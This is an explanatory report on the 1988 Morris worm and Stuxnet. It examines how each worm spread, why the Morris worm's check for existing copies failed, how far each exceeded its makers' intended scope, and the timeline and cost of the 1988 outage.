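# The Morris Worm and Stuxnet: How Self-Copying Programs Spread Beyond Their Makers' Limits

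## Self-copying programs and their intended scope

The Morris worm was a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in November 1988 and overloaded many of the computers it reached. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, wrote it and released it on 2 November from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction for computer crime and wrote that he had wanted to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was, using a program that would spread widely, take up little computing time and escape notice. Instead, copies accumulated on the same machines much faster than he had expected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding.

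Stuxnet was a self-copying program for Windows computers, probably made by the United States and Israel and apparently intended to sabotage uranium enrichment in Iran. The antivirus firm VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010, at least a year after its release. The security company Symantec analysed the code in its *Stuxnet Dossier* and found that it was ultimately meant to alter the instructions in programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run machinery. An engineer loads a program onto a PLC from a Windows computer, after which the PLC works by itself. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed an older version and identified the target as the enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet spread far beyond that plant, and by 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150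 countries.

No government had claimed Stuxnet by July 2026, according to WTOP News' *America 250* (2026), although many observers hold the United States and Israel responsible. In June 2012, David Sanger of the New York Times, relying on unnamed participants, described a joint American and Israeli programme called Olympic Games. D'Ascanio (2015) reprints much of his article in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a teaching case on the law of war. The Washington Post attributed the attack to the same two countries that month, citing officials, in a report excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012). Outsiders cannot check how far the two papers' sources overlapped. The code does not settle the question either. Symantec's analysts found a few suggestive names and dates in it but warned against drawing conclusions from them, because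 attackers have a strong motive to plant clues that point to someone else.

### Worms, viruses and hosts

Both programs are worms. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run by itself and copy a fully working version of itself to other machines. It defines a virus as code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until that program runs. The word "worm" comes from "tapeworm", John Brunner's name for self-copying programs in his 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox PARC borrowed it for programs they had built to do useful work across a network.

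Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis of the 1988 program from MIT, still called it a virus. Their argument depended on what counts as the host, the thing the program inhabits. They considered the network, the computer, the program and the process (a running program), and decided that the biological comparison worked best for processes, because the 1988 program got into a machine by tricking a running service into starting a copy. Spafford replied that computer professionals already have a good meaning for "host", namely a computer. He also described their argument as treating the whole internet as the host, a reading that Eichin and Rochlis consider and reject.

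In this report, a host is a computer on which a copy of the program runs or could run. This follows Spafford's usage, which is more practical here because the trouble in 1988 came from many copies running on one machine, and we couldn't count copies per host if every copy had its own host.

Stuxnet fits the definition of a worm a little less neatly. It copied itself over local networks and onto removable drives, but it also infected the project folders where engineers keep their PLC programs, and ran when someone opened the project. This is close to how a virus spreads, and McDonald and colleagues found that the oldest version spread only this way. The later versions, which accounted for most of the spread, also had methods that didn't depend on project folders.

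A worm's propagation is the part of its behaviour that finds new hosts and places copies on them. Its payload is whatever it does on a host besides copying itself. Symantec makes the same distinction when it refers to Stuxnet's "spreading and payload routines".

The Morris worm did almost nothing but spread. It guessed users' passwords, but Spafford found that it used them only to break into more machines, and Eichin and Rochlis established that it neither destroyed data nor left anything behind to do damage later. Stuxnet spread in order to deliver its payload, which rewrote the code on PLCs and hid the changes from their operators. A program's likely harm can't be judged from its payload alone. The Morris worm had almost no payload but still brought down computers across the United States, because copying uses up processor time and memory.

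### Why a worm repeats its faults

A fault in an ordinary program causes problems where the program runs. A rounding error in a payroll program, for example, affects only the company that uses it. A worm places working copies of itself on other computers, and each copy contains the same faults. If each copy places copies on three new hosts in its first hour and none after that, there will be 364 copies five hours after release. A programmer who then corrects the original leaves the fault in the other 363.

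Every copy of the Morris worm carried the same small, harmless error. Roughly once in every 15 infections, a copy tried to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but the code for sending it was wrong, so no copy ever did. Spafford could not tell whether Morris had hoped to monitor the worm that way or to throw suspicion on people at Berkeley. If the purpose was monitoring, the error kept him from tracking any of the copies.

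The same fault can do different amounts of damage on different hosts. Eichin and Rochlis found that the worm's check for existing copies was more likely to fail on a slow or busy machine, where an extra copy does the most harm. They also thought that a machine with several copies would infect others faster, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies, so the fault would also speed up the worm's spread. A programmer doesn't have to be unusually bad to make this kind of error. One that would take an afternoon to fix in an ordinary program can put a worm beyond its author's control, because the copies are on other people's machines before anyone notices.

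### Four parts of intended scope

Whether a worm has gone too far depends on its intended scope, which is the machines, number of copies, duration and effects its makers wanted, as far as the evidence shows. An investigator can measure each of these separately. The table's entries for Morris draw on the Second Circuit's account and Spafford's analysis, and those for Stuxnet draw on Symantec's reading of the code.

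| Part of intended scope | What to measure | What Morris apparently wanted | What Stuxnet's makers apparently wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines the worm reaches | Infected hosts, and whose they are | Many machines across a national network | The computers that program certain PLCs, and an uncertain number of others on the way |
| How many copies run on each host | Copies running at the same time | One, with exceptions that he expected to be rare | One, which gives way to newer versions |
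| How long copying continues | Time from release to the last new infection | No fixed end; each copy would stop when its host shut down | Until 24 June 2012 at the latest |
| What the copies do | Computing time, lost data, damaged machinery | Very little that a user would notice | Sabotage of particular machinery, hidden from its operators |

A worm can stay within some of its intended limits and exceed others. Imagine an administrator who writes a worm to update the 40 computers in one department, with one copy on each and a stop date of Friday. The department's network has no outside connection, so the worm reaches only those 40 computers, and it stops on Friday as planned. But its check for existing copies does not work, and by Wednesday each computer is running 30 copies, so many that nobody can open a document. The Morris worm went wrong in much the same way, by running too many copies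 on each machine. A long list of infected universities does not by itself show that it exceeded Morris's plan, because he wanted it to spread widely.

The "apparently" in the table rests on rather different evidence for each program. For Morris, there is a trial record. As a defendant, he had an obvious interest in describing his aims as mild, but the code supports his account to some extent, since a programmer who wanted to crash machines would not need to make the program check for existing copies.

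No named maker of Stuxnet has given testimony about its intended reach, and the accounts of it conflict. Sanger's officials, in the article that D’Ascanio reprints, said that the worm should never have left the machines at Natanz. In a December 2010 analysis included in the same teaching case, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows nuclear programmes, said that Stuxnet spread unintentionally but also that its design required it to spread, to improve the odds that an infected computer would pass it to the right removable drive. Symantec's analysts call the infections outside the target an unintentional side effect in one place, but suggest in another that the attackers may have accepted them as necessary. If the makers did accept them, many of those 100,000 computers were within the intended scope even though they were not part of the target. A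 map of infections shows only where the worm went, so it cannot settle whether its makers accepted that spread.

### Spread limits, payload conditions and recall

A spread limit is a rule in the program that restricts copying. Stuxnet had several, including the June 2012 date in the table and a rule that made the copy on a removable drive delete itself after infecting three computers. The Morris worm's main spread limit was a check for other copies on the same host. The check was meant to prevent reinfection, the arrival of another copy on a host that already runs one, but Morris deliberately weakened it with an exception for one case in seven.

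A payload condition is a rule that determines whether the payload acts on a given host. Stuxnet rewrote a PLC's code only where it found one particular kind of industrial installation. On any other host, the sabotage code stayed idle while the worm kept copying itself. A payload condition can therefore work perfectly even as the worm infects more than 100,000 hosts. The condition spares bystanders' machinery, but they still have to remove the worm from their computers. It also doesn't protect them from faults in the propagation code, which runs whether or not the condition is met.

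A worm can be restricted without containing a rule that limits it. The Morris worm could run on only two families of computer, the Sun 3 and the VAX, because Morris had supplied compiled versions for no others. This probably should not be counted as a limit he set on its spread, since the program had no instruction to avoid other types. Eichin and Rochlis note that it did not try to identify the machine it had entered and tried both versions in turn. On other types neither version would run, but the attempt still used some of the machine's resources.

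Recall is the makers' ability to stop or remove copies after release. Spread limits and payload conditions are built into every copy and require no further action, but recall requires a channel from the makers to the copies that survives whatever the worm does to the network. Morris had no such channel, so when he realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent other programmers anonymous instructions for killing the worm. According to the Second Circuit, traffic had clogged the route and the message arrived too late.

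Stuxnet's makers had prepared better. Its copies contacted two web addresses the makers controlled and could fetch and run new code from them. Symantec also found an uninstall routine in the program, which the makers could in principle have sent an instruction to use. When Symantec's analysts wrote, they had seen no new code arrive from those addresses, and other parties had already redirected both to cut the makers off.

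Even an intact channel would have had trouble reaching the copies that mattered most, which were inside Natanz. The plant was behind an air gap, meaning that no network connection joined its systems to the internet. Code can cross an air gap only if somebody carries it over, typically on a removable drive or a laptop, and that is a large part of why anyone would make such a weapon copy itself. The gap also blocks outgoing traffic. Symantec's analysts inferred that the makers had built everything needed for the sabotage into the program because the key computer would probably have no internet access. A copy without internet access could still get a newer version from an infected computer on the same local network, or from an infected project file that an engineer opened. Otherwise, the only limits on it were the ones its makers had written in before release.

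## How the Morris worm copied itself, and why its check for existing copies failed

Morris had no way to recall the worm, so he depended on its check for existing copies to limit their number. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart over the following days, and their analyses explain how it copied itself and why the check failed.

Spafford (*The Internet Worm Program*, 1988) compared three reconstructions of the code and found that they agreed except in the most minor details. Seeley (*A Tour of the Worm*, 1989) worked from more than 3,200 lines of code that he and other programmers had recovered from the compiled program. These analyses and the one by Eichin and Rochlis at MIT are not independent, because Seeley and the MIT team helped produce the versions Spafford studied. But the MIT team also ran the worm on a separate test network, so they could compare their reading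 of the code with its behaviour.

### One copying cycle

Morris didn't have to supply a list of targets, because each copy of the worm looked for addresses on the machine it was running on. The machine's routing table named gateways, which pass traffic from one network to another. System files listed other machines whose users could log in without a password. This trust was often mutual, so the listed machines were promising targets. Users' mail-forwarding files named machines where they had other accounts. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, points out that these files were especially useful, because a machine where somebody expects to receive mail probably runs a mail program, and mail was one of the worm's ways in. The worm tried gateways first, then machines named in the files, then random addresses.

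To enter a machine, a copy of the worm had to start that machine's command interpreter, the program that carries out typed commands. The copy tried up to three methods in a fixed order and stopped at the first that worked.

A copy of the worm first tried a trusted login. Berkeley Unix, the family of operating systems the worm attacked, let administrators and users name other machines from which people could run commands without a password. The copy requested a remote command interpreter under the account it was already using, and got one if the target trusted that account.

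If this failed, the copy tried finger, a service that supplies details such as a user's full name or office number. The finger program set aside 512 bytes for an incoming request but did not check its length. The worm sent 536 bytes, most of them machine instructions, and the surplus overwrote the record of where the program should go next. The machine then ran the worm's instructions, which started a command interpreter. This worked only on VAX computers. Morris hadn't adapted it for the Sun 3, although when Spafford asked three graduate students at Purdue to do so, they needed less than three hours.

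The last of the three methods used sendmail, the program that handled mail on most of these machines. Sendmail's debugging mode let a sender put a command where the recipient's address belonged, and many vendors and administrators had left this mode available. The worm mailed a short program and the commands to run it. The method failed at sites that processed incoming mail in batches every 30 to 90 minutes, because the infecting copy waited only two minutes for a response.

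The worm also spread by guessing passwords. Any user could read the file that held the encrypted passwords, so a copy could encrypt its guesses and compare the results without causing failed logins. It tried an empty password, then simple variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the 24,474 words in the system's spelling dictionary. Spafford cites earlier work suggesting that the simple variations alone might reveal up to 30% of passwords where users knew little about security. After a correct guess, the copy tried the same password on other machines where that user had an account.

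Whichever route it had used, the infecting copy first sent over a 99-line program, which Eichin and Rochlis call the grappling hook. The target machine compiled and ran the hook, which connected back to the infecting machine and fetched the main program in two versions, one for each type of computer, along with the hook's source code for use in later infections. Once one version started, it read the files into memory, deleted them from the disk and took the name of an ordinary command interpreter.

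From then on the worm ran in a loop. It guessed some passwords, waited 30 seconds, guessed some more, and replaced itself with a fresh process so that no single process built up a conspicuous amount of computing time. Then it attacked other machines, usually until it had infected one, waited two minutes and started again. Each copy kept a list of the machines it had infected and did not attack them a second time. However, it did not pass the list on, so every new copy started with no record of earlier infections.

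### No payload, no boundary and no stop command

The worm had no destructive payload, and Seeley found that it made no special use of administrator privileges if it obtained them.

Morris also did not restrict the worm to particular networks. Eichin and Rochlis note that it did not distinguish between the Arpanet, a research network, and the Milnet, which belonged to the Department of Defense. It stayed off some other networks, such as BITNET, only because its attacks relied on internet protocols.

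The worm also had no working stop command. In Orman's words, it had "no global information and no point of control". The only messages that could make a copy quit came from another copy on the same machine, as part of the duplicate check. That check was the closest thing the program had to a limit on copying, but it applied to each machine separately. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would not have limited how many machines the worm infected.

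### The duplicate check, step by step

Eichin and Rochlis describe the check as a conversation between a new copy and one that is already listening for others. It went as follows:

1. The new copy starts and tries to infect another machine. The check begins only after this first attack.
2. The new copy draws a random number. In one case out of seven it skips all the remaining steps and carries on indefinitely.
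3. Otherwise, it tries to connect to port 23357 on its own machine. A port is a numbered channel through which programs communicate, and an earlier copy would be listening on this one. If nothing answers, the new copy starts listening there itself.
4. If a copy does answer, the two exchange fixed numbers that identify them as copies of the worm.
5. Each then sends the other a random number, and both add the two numbers together. If the sum is even, the new copy marks itself to quit. If the sum is odd, the listening copy marks itself to quit, and the new copy takes its place on the port.
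6. The marked copy goes on working. It quits at the end of a loop, but only after it has tried more than ten words from its built-in list against the passwords on the machine.

Seeley assigns odd and even the other way round in step 5, but each copy still has a 50% chance of surviving.

The delay in step 6 was long. According to Seeley, the program called its guessing routine twice per loop and tried one word from the list on each call. Before it reached the list, it also had to read the password file and try variations on users' names. On these figures, a new copy that lost the draw had to complete at least seven loops before it could quit. The two waits in each loop total two and a half minutes, so the copy stayed for more than 17 minutes even if the guessing took no time, and it could infect another machine in every loop. The delay was longer on a busy machine because the guessing took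 longer.

Early in the outbreak, someone suggested that administrators could stop the worm by changing their system libraries, which every new copy used, so that each copy would start with its mark already set. Eichin and Rochlis judged that this did almost nothing, because a marked copy still guessed passwords and attacked other machines before it quit.

The delay may have been deliberate. Spafford noticed that each copy shuffled its lists of passwords and machines into a random order, so that several copies on one host would try different targets. He concluded that the programmer was not very concerned about multiple copies and allowed them for a while to speed up the spread. If so, Morris intended the delay but misjudged how many copies would arrive while those marked to quit were still running.

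### Two accounts of the one-in-seven rule

Spafford calls the copies that skipped the check in step 2 "immortal". They never took part in a draw, so they could not lose one. They also did not listen on the port, so later copies could not find them. Each ran until somebody killed it or its host shut down.

The Second Circuit described this rule differently. It said the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. If the response was "yes", the worm did not copy itself, except after every seventh "yes", when it did. The table compares this account with the findings of the code analyses.

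| | The court's account | The code analyses |
|---|---|---|
| When the check takes place | Before copying | After the new copy has arrived, started and attacked another machine |
| The exception | The worm copies itself after every seventh "yes" | One new copy in seven, at random, never makes contact |
| What happens in other cases | No copying | Two copies draw lots, and the loser quits later |
| Cost to the host when the check works | Answering a question | Compiling and running a copy for at least a quarter of an hour |

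Both versions let through about one surplus copy in seven, which is probably why the difference between them rarely gets attention. But the difference affects the load on a machine. Under the court's rule, six out of seven repeated attempts would have added almost no load. In the actual program, every attempt that got through put a working copy on the machine, and the check could only remove it afterwards. The code is better evidence of what the worm did than the court's summary, because the judges had to settle a question about intent and did not need the program's exact logic.

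The code doesn't show why Morris added the exception, so the analysts had to guess. Spafford thought it was probably a defence against fake copies. Someone could have run a small program on port 23357 that imitated a listening copy, waited for the new copy's random number, and then chose a number that made the new copy lose every time. The identifying numbers exchanged in step 4 offered little protection, since they were the same in every copy and anyone who took the worm apart could read them. Seeley suggested that the exception was a precaution against a listening copy that had stopped responding. According to the court, Morris was concerned that other programmers would make their computers falsely answer "yes", which supports Spafford's explanation.

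This fear was reasonable for someone who wanted the worm to survive, but it led him to weaken the only part of the program that limited the number of copies. Anything that made real copies quit reliably would also have let defenders make them quit. The defences that worked stopped new copies from starting, without involving the check. Administrators renamed the compiler or created a directory with the name the worm needed for its own program file.

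### Other faults in the check

The one-in-seven rule was deliberate, but Eichin and Rochlis also found several situations in which copies escaped the check by accident. In a test setup, they saw multiple copies get past it.

One of these arose when several copies reached a clean machine at about the same time. Each looked for a listening copy, found none and tried to take over the port. Only one could succeed. The rest got an error and stopped trying, so later checks couldn't find them. A similar problem occurred if several new copies arrived while an older one was listening. If the first of them won its draw, the older copy closed the port, and the other new copies lost their connections and kept running. The copies only had to arrive within a short window, which Eichin and Rochlis put at 5 to 20 seconds in most cases and sometimes longer.

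Slow machines caused further failures. Each copy allowed the other only ten seconds to send its random number. A machine that was busy compiling more grappling hooks could easily take longer, which ended the exchange. Spafford found that any error at this stage produced an immortal copy, just as the one-in-seven rule did. Each surplus copy slowed the machine and made the next check more likely to fail. Orman describes this as a limit that grew weaker as the number of infections rose.

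Two programming errors made the listening copies slower to respond. The program was supposed to pause its password guessing after every ten accounts to check for a new copy. Spafford found that in one stage of the guessing, the counter for these pauses never increased, so the program did not pause after the first accounts. Morris had put no pauses in the long final stage, which used the system's dictionary. A new copy that arrived during one of these stretches had to wait for an answer and might time out before getting one.

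Another fault that Spafford describes probably did much less harm than he suggests. In each loop, if any of the worm's main methods of finding a target failed, the program called a routine for infecting machines on the local network. Once a copy had used up its gateways, this would happen in every loop. Spafford lists this among the reasons hosts became overloaded and warns that it could lead to exponential growth on a local network. But he notes in a footnote that the routine had a bug. It returned immediately whenever its target was on a directly connected network, which local machines always are, so it never infected any of them.

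Eichin and Rochlis reached the same conclusion about the routine, and their monitoring never detected an attack on a randomly generated address. Seeley found the bug too, although he allowed that he might have misunderstood the code. He added that the bug made little difference, because the lists of trusted machines would have led the worm to nearly all the local hosts anyway. Local machines did keep reinfecting one another, most likely through those lists rather than the faulty loop.

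The way the worm kept track of infected machines was a more important cause of repeated infection. A new copy started without its parent's list of infected machines, so it attacked the machine it had come from, and the others its parent had infected, as if they were clean. Each copy also cleared its own list of infected and resistant machines after 12 hours, apparently in case earlier attacks had failed because a network was down, and it could then infect the same hosts again. This reset can't explain the trouble on the first night, since many machines became unusable within an hour or two, but it would have kept reinfection going on any network where copies were still running the next day.

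### A worked example

None of the analyses calculates how much damage the one-in-seven rule could have done if the rest of the check had worked perfectly. The simplified model below is the report author's own.

Suppose the worm can infect all *H* machines on a local network. An immortal copy on one of them infects each of the other *H* − 1 machines once. On average, one in seven of these new copies is also immortal, so each immortal copy produces (*H* − 1)/7 more. The check removes the others. The number of immortal copies grows from generation to generation if (*H* − 1)/7 is greater than 1, which is true on any network with more than eight machines.

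With 50 machines, each immortal copy produces 49/7 = 7 more, so successive generations contain 1, 7, 49 and 343 copies. The last generation alone averages about seven copies per machine, and the earlier copies are still running because immortal copies don't quit.

Morris could have made the exception rarer. At one in seventy, each immortal copy would leave an average of (*H* − 1)/70 successors, so the number of immortal copies would grow only on networks with more than 71 machines. This would protect the network of 50 machines but not one of 500. The table shows the average number of immortal copies in each generation.

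| Generation | One in 7, 50 machines | One in 70, 50 machines | One in 70, 500 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 7 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| Second | 49 | 0.49 | 51 |
| Third | 343 | 0.34 | 362 |

More generally, an exception of one in *k* produces more and more immortal copies on any network with more than *k* + 1 machines. No fixed value is safe without an upper limit on the number of machines a copy can reach, and Morris didn't know how many of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers his worm could enter. If a copy could reach 5,000 machines, the exception would have to be about one in 5,000 or rarer. An exception that rare would be useless against fakes, because a fake listening copy would catch practically every new arrival, so there was probably no good value for Morris to choose.

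Under the same model, a small trial might not have revealed the problem. On a test network of five machines, each immortal copy would leave 4/7 of a successor on average, so the line would soon die out. Spafford thought the worm had been tested little or not at all, and said that testing more than its separate parts would not have been simple.

The model's most serious omission is that ordinary copies spread too. If one ordinary copy on each of 50 machines infects the other 49, then 2,450 new copies arrive, and about 350 of them are immortal. An ordinary new copy that wins its draw also starts with an empty list and attacks every machine again. The threshold of eight machines therefore applies only to the model, and a smaller network would not have been safe from the real worm.

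In other respects, the model overstates the worm's spread. It assumes that every attack succeeds, machines never slow down or crash, and nobody kills any copies. It ignores time, although a copy that infected one machine per loop would need about two hours to reach 49 others. It also gives only averages. On a network of eight machines, for example, the first immortal copy would have about a one-in-three chance of leaving no successors.

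### Whether the one-in-seven rule alone caused the overload

Popular accounts usually blame the overload on the one-in-seven rule, as did the Second Circuit. The court wrote that Morris had underestimated how often a computer would be asked whether it already had a copy, so his ratio led to far more copying than he had expected. The people who read the code did not single out the rule. Seeley calls it "one culprit" and also blames the late start of the check, the delay before a losing copy quit, and the fact that new copies had no record of earlier infections. Spafford says only that the rule contributed to the load. Eichin and Rochlis emphasize the timing faults most.

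The popular account can be tested against Seeley's log of events at the University of Utah. The worm infected the computer science department's main machine at 8:49 in the evening, Pacific time. By 10:06 the machine had reached its limit of 100 running processes and nobody could use it. An administrator killed the copies at 10:20, but by 10:41 reinfection had driven the load average to 27. The load average is the number of jobs waiting for the processor, averaged over a minute. It was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night, and above 20 the machine slowed drastically.

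That reading came 21 minutes after the clean-up. A new copy that lost its draw took more than 17 minutes to quit, so nearly all the copies that arrived in this period would still have been running, whether or not they were immortal. The one-in-seven rule can account for only about a seventh of them. This calculation is rough, because some of the waiting jobs must have been compilers working on further infections, and the log does not separate these from the worm itself. But it strongly suggests that the main problem on this machine was how fast copies arrived and how long it took any of them to quit. Even without the exception, the machine would probably have become unusable that evening.

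The exception would have mattered more over time. Marked copies eventually quit if the machine was still fast enough for them to finish their guesses, while immortal copies stayed and kept infecting other machines. In the worked example, the rule alone eventually fills a network of 50 machines, even though every other part of the check works. The popular account is therefore right that the rule was dangerous, but the rule was not the whole explanation, and correcting the ratio would not have made the worm safe.

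Nobody has measured how much each fault contributed. Seeley said he would be interested in simulating the worm's population controls, but his paper does not include a simulation. The conclusion that several faults worked together is based on the code, a test at MIT of the worm's check for existing copies, and logs from a few sites. Spafford attributed the faults to a programmer who did not understand how the worm would spread.

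## The 1988 outage and what Morris had intended

Staff at Berkeley noticed the worm on the evening of its release because one of their machines was unusually busy. Over the next day, extra copies disabled computers across the United States, and the people trying to stop the worm had trouble reaching one another.

### From the first logged infection to the fixes

The first recorded infection was at Cornell. According to Eichin and Rochlis, an analyst at the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, found tests of the worm's mail attack in the university's mail logs from 19 October 1988 onwards. On 2 November the program started at 5:01:59 pm Eastern time and infected a second Cornell machine at 5:04 pm.

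Investigators disagreed about whether this was the release or a last test. Paul Graham, a Harvard graduate student who knew Morris well, told the New York Times that the worm had started at MIT, on a machine somebody had logged into from Cornell. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and security expert at Harvard, also believed it had started at MIT. The Second Circuit accepted MIT as the starting point and wrote that Morris chose it to hide his connection with the worm. A commission that Cornell appointed put the release shortly after 7:26 pm. The university's newspaper summarised the commission's report the following April, and the Purdue user comer (1989) reposted the article to Usenet, an early system of public discussion groups, under the title *a nice summary of the Cornell report*.

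The first infections elsewhere suggest that the 5 pm entry was a test. Seeley dates the worm's files on the MIT machine to about 9 pm Eastern time and the first known West Coast infection, at the RAND Corporation, to 9:24 pm. A worm loose at Cornell since 5:04 pm would probably have reached other sites sooner. The gap is missing from Spafford's chronology, which lists MIT at 6 pm and RAND at 6:30 pm Eastern, but these look like Pacific times he forgot to convert. The evidence is weak, though, because system logging on the MIT machine had been broken for two weeks and its record of logins later disappeared.

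The table combines the three chronologies, with all times in Eastern time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wed 2 Nov, 5:02 pm | The program starts at Cornell |
| About 9 pm | Worm files appear on the MIT machine; the worm reaches Stanford |
| 10:04 pm | The worm infects a gateway at Berkeley, where staff soon notice the load |
| 11:40 pm | Berkeley staff work out the mail and trusted-login attacks |
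| Thu 3 Nov, 2:28 am | Peter Yee of NASA, working at Berkeley, warns a large mailing list |
| 3:34 am | Andrew Sudduth of Harvard sends an anonymous warning to the same list |
| 5:54 am | Keith Bostic of Berkeley posts a fix for sendmail and advises renaming the compiler |
| 11:30 am | The Defense Communications Agency closes the mail links between the Arpanet and the Milnet |
| 7:21 pm | A programmer at Rochester publishes a description of the finger attack |
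| 10:18 pm | Bostic posts fixes for both finger and sendmail |
| Fri 4 Nov, 11:00 am | The mail links reopen |
| Tue 8 Nov | Most machines are back on the network |

If the commission's release time is right, the first useful fix came about ten and a half hours after release, and fixes for both programs came about 27 hours after release. The second set of fixes was corrupted in transit and did not reach many sites until Friday. Monitors recorded attacks from surviving copies until early December.

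### How surplus copies disabled a machine

Every copy used processor time to guess passwords, and each new arrival also ran the compiler. On Princeton's main machine the load average reached 68 shortly after midnight, and the machine crashed. As the load rose, copies filled the process table, the operating system's limited list of running programs. Once it was full, nobody could start another program, including the commands administrators needed to find and kill the copies. Utah's main machine became unusable in this way when it reached its limit of 100 processes. Spafford gives that machine a load average of 100, but the highest load in Seeley's log is 37, so Spafford may have confused the load with the process limit.

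Other machines failed completely when they ran out of swap space, the part of a disk that holds data that does not fit in memory. The worm could also fill ordinary disk space, because a bug kept it from deleting the files it had sent if compiling a new copy took more than 30 seconds. On one Utah machine, 86 sets of these files piled up in five and a half hours.

Restarting a machine removed the copies on it, but infected neighbours sent more, and Seeley writes that restarted machines were overloaded again within minutes. One machine in the physics department at Chicago logged more than 225 attacks from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 am. At the University of Pennsylvania the worm made 210 attempts in 12 hours, all on machines that were not vulnerable.

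The overload also delayed the response. On Thursday morning, the infected machines at Purdue were too busy for Spafford to read his mail, which included Bostic's warning and the first fix. He mistook the problem for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

### Where the figure of 6,000 machines came from

Popular accounts often say that the worm infected 6,000 machines, or 10% of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis trace these figures to a television interview at MIT late on Thursday evening. Two members of MIT's computing staff told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts, a number from a conference talk the month before. They also estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 hosts at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call this infection rate "a pure guess". Some reporters explained how they had calculated 6,000 from these numbers, but others wrote only that the worm had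 hit at least 6,000 machines.

Even an accurate count at MIT would have been a poor basis for a national figure. The worm ran only on certain types of machine, and sites differed in how many of these they had and how well they had secured them. MIT's largest computing project had already switched off sendmail's debugging mode, and none of its main servers caught the worm. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found copies on between a third and a half of them. A Stanford administrator reported that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus, which he thought numbered about 2,500. If he was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,200 infected machines, about six times as many as the MIT staff had guessed for theirs.

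Later estimates did not settle how many computers the worm infected. Seeley wrote of "hundreds or thousands". Spafford at first put the share below 5%, which would be fewer than 3,000 computers. His 2003 paper, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, citing only "some estimates". The top of that range may repeat the MIT guess. Cornell's commission could not confirm the 6,000 and concluded only that the total was "surely in the thousands". A better count is unlikely, because the worm deleted its own files, a restart removed it from memory, and many sites kept few logs or soon discarded them.

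The total number of infected machines is also little help in judging whether the worm exceeded Morris's plan, since he wanted it to spread widely. The overload came from the number of copies on each machine, and nobody estimated that number for the network as a whole.

### What the outage cost

Estimates of the cost vary even more. The Second Circuit wrote that dealing with the worm cost each installation between $200 and more than $53,000, but gave no total. Ten days after the release, The Harvard Crimson (1988) reported Stoll's estimate of $2 million in total, which included lost computer time and the labour of removing the worm. An association of computer security companies estimated about $96 million. Cornell's commission called that figure "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving", presumably because the association's members stood to gain from public alarm.

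Rough arithmetic supports the commission. Spread over 6,000 machines, Stoll's total comes to about $330 each and the association's to $16,000. The larger amount seems far too high for a program that damaged no files and disappeared when its host shut down. For the total to reach $96 million, about 1,800 installations would each have had to bear costs of $53,000, near the top of the court's range. Stoll's figure is more plausible, but he made it while some sites were still cleaning up, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

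### The warning that arrived two days late

Morris's only known attempt to stop the worm was the anonymous message that Sudduth posted at 3:34 am on Thursday, after Morris had phoned him. It warned that a virus might be loose on the internet and listed three precautions: repairing or switching off finger, rebuilding sendmail without its debugging mode, and switching off a service that let remote users run commands with a password. These steps, as Eichin and Rochlis list them, would have prevented many new infections, but they left the trusted-login route open and would not have stopped copies already running.

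Sudduth sent the message through a computer at Brown University. A mail relay that served many universities accepted it at 3:47 am on Thursday, 13 minutes after he had posted it. Eichin and Rochlis write that the relay held it for 20 hours, but the mail headers they reproduce show a delay of more than 46 hours. The next machine received the message at 11:23 pm Pacific time on Friday, which was 2:23 am on Saturday in the east. Seeley also puts the delay at almost two days. Eichin and Rochlis seem to have compared the clock times and overlooked the change of date.

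Sources disagree about why the warning was delayed. It reached the relay quickly, but Seeley explains that the operators had shut the relay down to fight the worm, and Eichin and Rochlis also think this the likely cause. If so, the warning was blocked by the operators' attempt to protect themselves rather than directly by the worm's traffic. The Second Circuit, however, wrote that the network route was clogged, and Spafford blames the load on the network and its machines.

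Prompt delivery of Sudduth's message would have helped, though it would not have prevented the outage. By 3:34 am the worm had already reached most of the sites in Spafford's chronology. But the message described the finger attack almost 16 hours before anyone else published it, and machines were repeatedly reinfected throughout Thursday.

Morris could have tried other channels, because telephones still worked and Yee's warning an hour earlier had included a number at Berkeley. But according to the article that comer reposted, the commission found that Morris made "only minimal efforts" to halt the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility about it. Sudduth admitted on Saturday that he had written the anonymous warning. He said he had left his name off because he did not want to answer questions about how he knew.

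### Harm from disconnection

Some of the disruption came from efforts to stop the worm. Many sites cut themselves off from the network, closed their mail service or switched off whole groups of machines. At SRI, at least half of the machines that staff shut down were not infected. The Defense Communications Agency kept the mail links between the military network and the Arpanet closed for nearly 24 hours. Some sites were still offline more than three weeks later because their administrators doubted that their systems were secure.

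Some of these measures were more sensible than others. Full disconnection was inconvenient, but it kept the worm out. MIT's Media Lab chose it because copies of the worm were taking computing power from work in progress, a much bigger problem for its staff than losing the network. Closing only the mail service was much worse, because it blocked instructions for removing the worm but still let the worm in through finger or a guessed password. If a site relayed mail for others, closing the service cut off their mail too. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 pm.

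MIT and Berkeley stayed connected, and their programmers did much of the work of analyzing the worm. They relied mainly on people they already knew, phoning one another, exchanging code in the middle of the night, and using a mailing list Spafford had put together from his own contacts. Eichin and Rochlis point out that the groups that made the most progress also had the operating system's source code, which many commercial sites lacked.

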